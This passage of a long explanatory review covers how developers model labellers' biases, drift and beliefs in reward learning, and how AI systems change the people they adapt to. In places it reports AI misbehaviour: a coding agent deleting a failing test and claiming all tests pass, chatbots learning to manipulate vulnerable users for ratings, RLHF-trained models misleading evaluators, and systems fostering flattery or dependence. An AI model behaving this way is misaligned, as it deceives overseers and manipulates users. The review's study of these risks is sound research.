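The PluriHarms figure exaggerates the inconsistency. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request to be more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings counted as inconsistent, the person rated the request the researchers considered more harmful over 15 points higher, as a consistent person should. The three pairs of requests with the same meaning are better evidence. For these, 29 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per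 cent by more than 30.

The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a much larger pool of 43,933 similar pairs, 55 per cent were inconsistent, compared with 20 per cent. People also gave these ratings during whole conversations, so the same reply may have deserved a different rating in a different context.

People can also rate inconsistently without changing their preferences. Someone who rates two answers 80 and 40 on Monday and 65 and 25 on Tuesday has lowered both ratings by 15 points but still prefers the same answer. Most reward models learn from comparisons, and these datasets can't show how often people reverse their comparisons.

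Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical reply from the same model. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. A developer should probably discard a non-attitude, but could learn from a constructed preference by asking a clearer question. However, the researchers classified the cases partly by the content of the conversation, so the data don't independently confirm that greetings produce non-attitudes and moral questions produce constructed preferences.

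Removing inconsistent labellers can introduce a new bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers simulated panels of five, the majority verdict was reversed on 17 requests if they drew only on the more consistent half, and on 11 if they drew only on the less consistent half. Some of the reversals may therefore come simply from using half the people. Filtering out the less consistent labellers would make the resulting model stricter, but nobody has shown that the stricter verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

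### Estimating each labeller's errors

Instead of removing people, a developer can estimate how accurate each one is and weight their labels accordingly. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It needs several people to label the same cases, but it doesn't need the correct answers:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the correct answer to each case.
2. Compare each labeller with these guesses to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake.
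3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three people label answers as harmful or safe, and the two kinds are equally common. Asha is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ben and Colin are right 60 per cent of the time. Asha calls an answer harmful, and the other two call it safe. A majority vote would label it safe, but the odds that it is harmful are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

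The method can find these accuracies because accurate people agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. If two people's errors are independent and their accuracies are *a* and *b*, then

2 × (share of cases on which they agree) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Three labellers give three such equations, enough to find three accuracies. But the equations fail if two of the labellers share a bias. The next table shows what happens if Ben and Colin are still right only 60 per cent of the time, but both judge answers by tone and so make mostly the same mistakes.

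| | Independent errors | Ben and Colin share a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Asha agrees with Ben, and with Colin | 58% | 58% |
| Ben agrees with Colin | 52% | 90% |
| Asha's estimated accuracy | 90% | 59% |
| Ben's and Colin's estimated accuracy | 60% | 95% |

When labellers share a bias, the method mistakes the best labeller for the worst. A developer can reduce this risk by including probes (items with known answers) and measuring every labeller against them.

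Another weakness of the equations is that accuracies of 10, 40 and 40 per cent fit the agreement rates in the first column exactly as well as 90, 60 and 60. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that labellers are right more often than not. This assumption is usually safe, but the developer can't check it from the labels.

The original method also gives each person fixed error rates, so it can't represent the labellers who drifted in the studies described earlier. Donmez and colleagues (2010) model each person's accuracy as changing by a small random amount from one case to the next. They update their estimate of it after every label and use the estimates to decide whom to ask next.

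An estimate of a labeller's accuracy becomes less certain with age because the accuracy can drift. Suppose the developer knows Asha's accuracy to within 3 percentage points, and it moves randomly by about half a point per case. After 100 cases without a label from her, the random steps add an uncertainty of 0.5 × √100, or 5 points. The total is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8 points, so it is worth asking her again. The same reasoning would help a deferral system decide when to check whether someone has recovered. But, like a simple agreement rate, the method cannot detect drift that the whole team shares.

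### Confidence and age

A simpler correction is to ask labellers how sure they are. If their errors are independent and someone who is *p* sure is right a share *p* of the time, their vote should have a weight of

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Someone who is 90 per cent sure gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is 60 per cent sure gets 0.41. One person who is 90 per cent sure of A therefore outvotes four who are each 60 per cent sure of B. If the confident person is right only 70 per cent of the time, the correct weight is 0.85, and the four should win.

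AISI wants to study this kind of weighting and distinguishes two ways to do it. The developer can give less weight to a labeller's less confident choices, or to labellers whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. The first is less likely to underweight modest people, because it compares each person only with themselves. Neither is likely to remove a shared bias, since people who are misled by a confident tone will often be confident in their choices.

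Developers can also give old comparisons less weight. Son and colleagues do this in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), for a form of training that uses people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. A comparison made at time *t*, out of *T* periods, gets a weight of

*γ*^(*T* − 1 − *t*),

where *γ* is between 0 and 1. If each period is a week and *γ* is 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about three months. With a steady supply, the weighted data then contain about as much information as 39 weeks of equally weighted comparisons. If *γ* is 0.8, the half-life is three weeks, but the data are worth only nine weeks of comparisons. Faster forgetting follows change more closely and makes the result noisier.

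Giving recent labels more weight suits a change in what people want, such as when users come to prefer shorter answers or the facts behind a question change. It is unsuitable when a labeller has become careless, because it gives the least weight to the older, better labels. It also doesn't correct for a daily cycle of tiredness, since both recent and older comparisons include some made on evenings when the labeller was tired.

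To correct for tiredness, a developer could instead include the labeller's time on task in the model and then use the scores it predicts for a fresh labeller. This requires showing the comparisons in random order, so that the estimated effect of tiredness doesn't include the effect of harder comparisons.

### What the labeller thought had happened

Some bad labels come from people whose preferences are fine but who are wrong about what the AI did. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that the program passes all its tests. A labeller assumes that the agent repaired the program and gives it a high rating. If the developer treats that rating as a judgement of what the agent actually did, the reward model learns to reward deleting tests.

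Lang and Forré propose modelling the labeller's beliefs in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). The developer treats the rating as a verdict on what the labeller *believed* the AI had done. In the example, this could mean

rating = (belief that it repaired the program) × (value of a repair) + (belief that it deleted the test) × (value of a deletion).

Suppose the labeller is 90 per cent sure that one agent made a repair and rates its work 8.8. Another agent's report is less convincing, so the labeller is only 40 per cent sure that it made a repair and rates its work 2.8. The developer can solve two equations for two unknowns and find that the labeller values a repair at 10 and a deletion at −2, even if both agents deleted the test.

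The calculation needs labellers whose beliefs vary. If nobody ever suspects a deletion, every rating is about repairs and gives no information on how people value deletions. The developer also has to know what the labellers believe. If the labeller in the example was certain of a repair the first time, so that 8.8 is the value of a repair, the true value of a deletion would be −1.2. Here the error is small and deletion is rated as bad either way, but in other cases the error could change the conclusion. Asking labellers what they think the agent did would help, and so would showing some of them the full record of its actions.

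### Values or biases?

All of these corrections depend on something outside the labels, such as an assumption that most people are right or that the newest preference is the one that counts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable.

A person can be modelled as a *reward function*, which represents what they want, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of their biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly those actions. In the simplest case, the planner produces them regardless of what the person wants.

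Suppose labellers choose longer answers more often than shorter ones. They may value detail, or they may value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it. They may even value brevity but be very bad at choosing what they want. If the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value plus the effect of bias, the developer can add any amount to the value difference and subtract it from the bias effect without changing any predicted choice.

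More data won't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. They show that this fails too, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- the person wants nothing, and simply acts this way;
- the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly;
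- the person wants the opposite of everything they do, and fails every time.

Each of these accounts is barely longer than a description of the actions alone. A realistic account would be longer because it would also have to specify how strong each bias is, for whom and in which situations. Every realistic account also has an opposite, with reversed wants and a reversed planner, that is about as simple. An AI that relied on simplicity to choose between accounts could therefore work against what people want.

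The objection also applies to ordinary reward modelling, which assumes that labellers value whatever they choose most often. This assumption is close to the second explanation, and it is questionable wherever labellers share a bias.

The language used to write explanations down affects which one is shortest, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language. They also conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and give supporting arguments but no proof. The result that any reward function can be fitted to any behaviour does not depend on the assumption or the conjecture.

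### Adding assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few may be enough for an AI to infer the rest.

A developer who suspects a bias towards long answers could pair each answer with a padded version that has the same content. If labellers choose the padded version 62 per cent of the time, padding adds ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. The developer can then subtract 0.49 from the score of any answer with similar padding. This correction assumes that padding has no value, a normative judgement that the experiment can't prove but most people would accept. It would be harder to agree on what to subtract for a comforting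 tone, since many people value comfort for its own sake. Correcting for strain in labellers also requires a normative judgement, because the developer has to decide that their rested preferences are the ones that count.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from behaviour with as few assumptions as possible. They simulated people who moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. In half of the versions, the simulated people also made random errors. A program had to infer from their movements which squares they valued.

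The researchers assumed that each simulated person planned in the same way on every grid. One method also learned from 7,000 grids on which it knew the rewards. Another had no known rewards, so it started by assuming that people plan nearly perfectly, then adjusted that assumption to fit their behaviour. The table shows the program's score when it acted on the inferred values, as a percentage of the best possible score. The averages for people with and without random errors come from the paper's detailed results.

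| How the program modelled people | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 87 | 47 |
| Assumed random errors only | 75 | 85 |
| Learned biases, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned biases, starting from near-perfect planning | 87 | 86 |
| Assumed perfect planning, with exact calculation | 96 | 48 |

The first four methods used a neural network that could only approximate planning, while the last calculated the plans exactly. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using the network. That is true when the simulated people made no random errors. Exact calculation then scored 96, even though most of those people were biased. With random errors, the exact method scored about half as much as the methods that learned biases. An exact method that allowed for random errors might have beaten them all,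 but the researchers did not report one.

The experiment also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. When the researchers removed the starting assumption that people plan nearly perfectly, the average score from acting on the inferred values fell from 86 per cent to 3 per cent, even though the program predicted people's movements on new grids better than before. A model of labellers can likewise predict their choices very well and still be wrong about what they value.

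These simulated people each had one main bias and planned the same way in every situation. But a real labeller may favour long answers about history and short ones about code. Shah and colleagues recommend that developers start from what psychologists know about biases and learn the rest from data.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Any model of a labeller will be partly wrong, which matters less if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) finds that this holds only under some conditions. In the worst case, Hong and Bhatia can construct a tiny bias that makes the inferred values arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the values is at most proportional to the error in the model, so halving the model's error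 halves the upper limit on the error in the values. They also checked the theory in simulated control tasks, using both artificial and human data.

A simple case shows how both results can hold. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B are *k* times the difference in value between them, plus a bias of 0.1 that the developer has left out. The error in the inferred difference is then 0.1/*k*. This is 0.1 if *k* is 1, but 10 if labellers can barely tell the answers apart and *k* is 0.01. A small bias therefore causes the largest errors where labellers can hardly judge quality, for example when they compare long programs that they don't fully understand.

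A known bias can make people's choices more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which reveals their preference to an observer who knows they are optimistic. An observer who assumes the person is rational may draw the wrong conclusion, so the error comes more from the wrong model of the person than from the bias itself.

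A small error in the scores can matter when a developer trains a chatbot on them. By the earlier formula, an error of 0.1 in the gap between two answers multiplies the odds of giving the wrong one by 2.7 if *λ* is 0.1, but only by 1.1 if *λ* is 1. A developer who is unsure about the labellers' biases therefore has a reason to choose a larger *λ*, which keeps the chatbot closer to its original behaviour, although it also learns less from the correct labels.

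## How the system changes the people it adapts to

All the methods described so far learn how people behave and then adapt to them. They assume that people will keep behaving that way, but working with the system can change them. Mou and colleagues, for example, let an expert's accuracy vary with time but not with the cases the system sends, so their model can represent an expert who tires but not one who gets out of practice. A real expert might get out of practice, pick up the system's errors, or become easier for the system to please.

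### Picking up an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 judgements answered "sad" for 65 per cent of new sets.

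A new group of 50 people then did the same task. Working alone, they answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the AI's rose from 51 per cent in the first block of 50 sets to 61 per cent in the last.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on other labels with the same small bias towards "sad".

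| Training labels | Labels correct | Labels "sad" | Classifier answers "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| People's judgements | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels | 50% | 53% | 100% |

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose the log-odds of a labeller saying "sad" are *ke* + *b*, where *e* is how sad the faces really are, *b* is the labeller's bias and *k* is how closely their answers follow the faces. A classifier that always gives the likelier label will answer "sad" whenever *e* is above −*b*/*k*. With careful labellers, *k* is large and a small bias towards "sad" hardly moves this cut-off. With labellers who are mostly guessing, *k* is close to zero and the same bias moves the cut-off so far that the classifier labels nearly every set "sad". Collecting more labels doesn't help, but keeping the classifier's probabilities would. A well-calibrated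 classifier trained on the random labels would give every set a 53 per cent chance of being sad, and the bias grows when the developer turns that probability into a yes-or-no answer.

People who learned from the same judgements did not exaggerate the bias in this way. They answered "sad" 55 per cent of the time, and a further group who saw these people's answers did not become measurably more biased. The AI's reputation also mattered. People's own "sad" answers reached only 55 per cent by the last block when they saw the AI's answers but believed they came from another person. They reached the same level when they saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

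The experiment covers only one turn of a feedback loop. The people who became biased were not the ones who had trained the AI, and the researchers did not train a second AI on the new answers. They also did not test how long the bias lasted.

People may take on only a small part of an AI's error. In another experiment, participants estimated the share of dots moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points. Their own estimates shifted by about 2 points over 30 trials. An accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate, and by the researchers' measures it influenced them as much as the biased one did. But people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them much more, so asking users whether an AI has affected their judgement is unlikely to reveal the bias it has introduced.

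### Errors that remain without the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested what happens when people stop receiving advice from an AI. Participants judged whether pictures of fictitious tissue showed a disease. For half of the participants, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was reversed. Under the first rule, the AI classified every kind of sample correctly except those with 40 per cent dark cells, which it always labelled diseased.

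In one experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's advice misjudged 35 per cent of these samples. When they then worked alone, they still misjudged 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people who had never had advice. In the next experiment, the error rate was 37 per cent with advice and 33 per cent afterwards. Practising alone first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7 per cent to 37 per cent when the advice began.

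Carelessness would have caused mistakes on other samples too. But after the advice stopped, people misjudged only 1 or 2 per cent of the samples with 60 per cent dark cells, which are just as hard and which the AI had judged correctly. They also classified five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second of these experiments, people who had just used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet. The AI's users seem to have shifted their decision threshold. Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but the unaided test came straight after the advice, so the shift might have worn off by the next day.

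About 81 per cent of the participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing mistakes isn't enough to prevent the effect. Explicit warnings help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three further experiments, in which people picked up less bias if they had read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time than if they had read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but people who got the warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

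### How errors reach the next training set

Labellers often start from a model's suggestion because correcting a label is quicker than writing one. Suppose the thousand decisions in the opening example become training labels. The AI got 900 cases right, but the person overrode 50 of those correct answers and accepted 80 of the AI's 100 errors. Only 870 of the labels are therefore correct, while 930 match the AI's answers. A developer who tests the AI on these labels will conclude that it is 93 per cent accurate, when it is actually 90 per cent accurate. A new model that got every case right would score only 87 per cent, so the developer would probably reject it.

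An error can also survive retraining. If the AI makes the same mistake on every case of some kind and labellers accept more than half of these mistakes, most labels for such cases will be wrong. A new model that gives the likelier label will then repeat the mistake, but it will avoid it if labellers accept fewer than half. Vicente and Matute's participants accepted a little over a third of the AI's mistakes, so a model trained on their labels could avoid repeating them. The person in the thousand cases accepts four-fifths, so a recurring mistake would carry over to the next model.

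One check is to collect some labels without showing the model's suggestions. At least some of these should come from people who have never worked with the model, because labellers who normally see its suggestions may have learned to make the same errors.

### Losing a skill

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation can weaken skills. She argues that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but still leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a process that rarely fails and take over when it does. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual has happened, but the operator now gets less practice. The first operators can rely on skills they learned before the job was automated, but later operators may never acquire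 them. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

A deferral system that handles the easy cases itself and passes only the hard ones to people creates the same problem. An experienced radiologist may manage well with only hard scans, but a trainee who never sees ordinary ones has little chance to learn what a normal scan looks like.

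The best-known evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, benign growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out growths. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

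The doctors did not start using the AI at random times, so something else may have changed too. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that an existing trend, the season or other differences between patients could also explain the fall. Comparing these centres with others that had no AI in the same months would have ruled out some of these explanations.

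Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged almost 28 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose skills built up over that long. After the AI arrived, it was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors may have got used to the help and looked less carefully on the days without it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, stayed at 0.06 per colonoscopy.

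A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
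| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, though not between patients, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 1.03 times as high after the AI as before it. The table seems to show that they kept part of the gain, but this may be because three of the seven, who had found relatively few growths from the start, did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last period. With the same adjustment, the experienced doctors' odds were 0.93 times as high, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so they could still have lost some ability.

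The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so if they missed more growths, these may have been mostly small ones, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. An AI that points out growths might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though their retrospective study covered only six doctors.

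### Never learning it

Help can also stop people acquiring a skill in the first place. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 online participants worked out the order of six objects from a list of clues. They did puzzles alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to an AI, then alone again for eight minutes. The AI was always right. It revealed the position of one object to some participants and three objects to others when they asked, which slightly lowered their score.

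In the last eight minutes, people who had been able to ask for three positions did about as well as those who had never had an AI. People who had been able to ask for one position did worse, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). One position was often too little to make a puzzle easier, and sometimes it repeated information already in the clues. Wu and colleagues suspect that asking for it interrupted people's reasoning without helping them much.

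The researchers paired the 24 people who asked the AI for help on more than 40 per cent of puzzles with people who had done equally well at the start but never asked for help. At the end, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly, while the others took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. The experiment can't show how much of this gap the AI caused, because participants chose how often to ask for help. Some may have learned more slowly than others who started equally well, and so had more reason to ask.

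Wu and colleagues also report that the three-position AI widened the gap between stronger and weaker participants. At the end, the stronger group placed 5.19 objects a minute and the weaker group 2.63, compared with 4.82 and 3.36 among people without AI. The claim depends on the difference between these two gaps, but they report significance tests only for each gap separately.

### When a system gains by changing people

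Nobody designed the AI in these experiments to change people. But a system that is rewarded for approval or agreement has an incentive to change them, because it can increase its reward either by giving better answers or by making people easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models how an AI system can change a person's preferences. Standard methods assume that these preferences stay fixed, but in this model they can change over time, and *θₜ* denotes the person's preferences at time *t*. If the system takes action *aₜ* in situation *sₜ*, the person values it at *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*; *θₜ*), and the action can also affect *θₜ₊₁*, their preferences at the next step. A system that maximises the sum of these values over time can therefore gain by steering the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

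Suppose a user rates careful feedback at 6 out of 10 and flattery at 5. After three sessions of flattery, they come to enjoy it and rate it at 9. The table shows the total over ten sessions, measured by three standards.

| Judged by | Always careful | Always flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings given at the time | 60 | 78 |
| The user's initial preferences | 60 | 50 |
| The user's final preferences | 60 | 90 |

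A system that maximises only the next rating will choose careful feedback, which is rated 6, over flattery, which is rated 5. One that maximises the total over five or more sessions will choose flattery. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter planning horizon can reduce the incentive to influence people. But it also prevents the system from planning for anything that takes time, such as teaching, and a system with a short horizon can still change people by accident.

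Judging everything by the user's initial preferences would avoid the flattery, but it would penalize a tutor whose student gradually came to value criticism. Another option is to use the preferences the person would have had without the system, but nobody can observe those, and they aren't necessarily better, since advertisers and friends influence people too. A stricter rule would allow an action only if the person would prefer it to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have, which could rule out almost anything useful. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and conclude that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

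Later experiments suggest that training can find these strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, and the chatbots learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A test on typical users would therefore have missed the problem. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment can't show how many real people would fall for the same tactics.

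*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with real people. Training on human approval made a model's answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time but no more accurate. The evaluators approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming tasks. The model exploited weaknesses the evaluators already had rather than changing the evaluators.

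*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, while increasing their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. People also preferred the flattering AI, so a developer who trained on their ratings would reward the flattery that caused these harms.

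### Correcting a bias or exploiting it

A developer can use the same model of a person to help them or to take advantage of them. If users give confident wording too much weight, the developer can correct for this bias by making the AI sound less sure when it is likely to be wrong, or exploit it by making the AI sound sure all the time. Users might be happier with the AI that always sounds sure.

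Where the right answer eventually becomes known, the developer can reward the system for correct decisions instead of approval. The system then gains nothing by pleasing someone who ends up wrong, but it may still gain by making people dependent. In the thousand cases, the pair gets 870 right, and would get 900 right if the person accepted everything the AI suggested. A system rewarded for the pair's accuracy could improve its score by teaching the person to stop checking. The pair would be more accurate until the AI began to fail in some new way, and by then the person would have lost the habit of checking.

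The developer could also reward how well people later do without the system. The learning-optimised policy of Buçinca and colleagues took this approach, but it hardly improved learning. Such a reward would discourage dependence, but it requires regularly testing people without the system, and some skills aren't worth keeping. For example, few people would want a calculator to withhold answers so that they stay good at long division.

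For questions of taste or value, there may be no right answer to reward. Someone has to decide which changes of mind are improvements, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that observing people's behaviour can't settle this. So none of these objectives guarantees that a system will correct biases rather than exploit them. A developer can still reduce the reward for exploiting biases by scoring the system partly on the judgements of people who have never used it, since it has had no chance to change them.

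### Records of workers' errors

A system that adapts to individuals may have to record when each person makes mistakes, slows down or accepts bad advice. An employer could use the same records to decide whom to promote or dismiss. The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, and a workplace deferral system could easily do both.

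The records are often too noisy to judge anyone fairly. Suppose 50 workers each accept 30 per cent of wrong advice, and each gets 20 probes. By chance alone, two or three will accept at least half of their probes and look much worse than their colleagues. A deferral system also gives people the hard cases, so a worker's error rate may depend more on the difficulty of the cases than on the worker's ability.

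Using the records for discipline would also make them less accurate. A worker who could lose their job for accepting planted mistakes has a reason to look for them, or to reject any advice that looks doubtful.

Mou and colleagues' proposal to use such records only for deferral therefore protects the system as well as the worker. An employer could support it by withholding individual results from managers, reporting only team averages, and letting workers see and challenge their own records. A system that adjusts for tiredness could also delete each day's results at the end of the shift. In some workplaces the system may not need those results at all, because in Mou and colleagues' tests a timetable that received no running record of a person's mistakes performed about as well as the network that received one.
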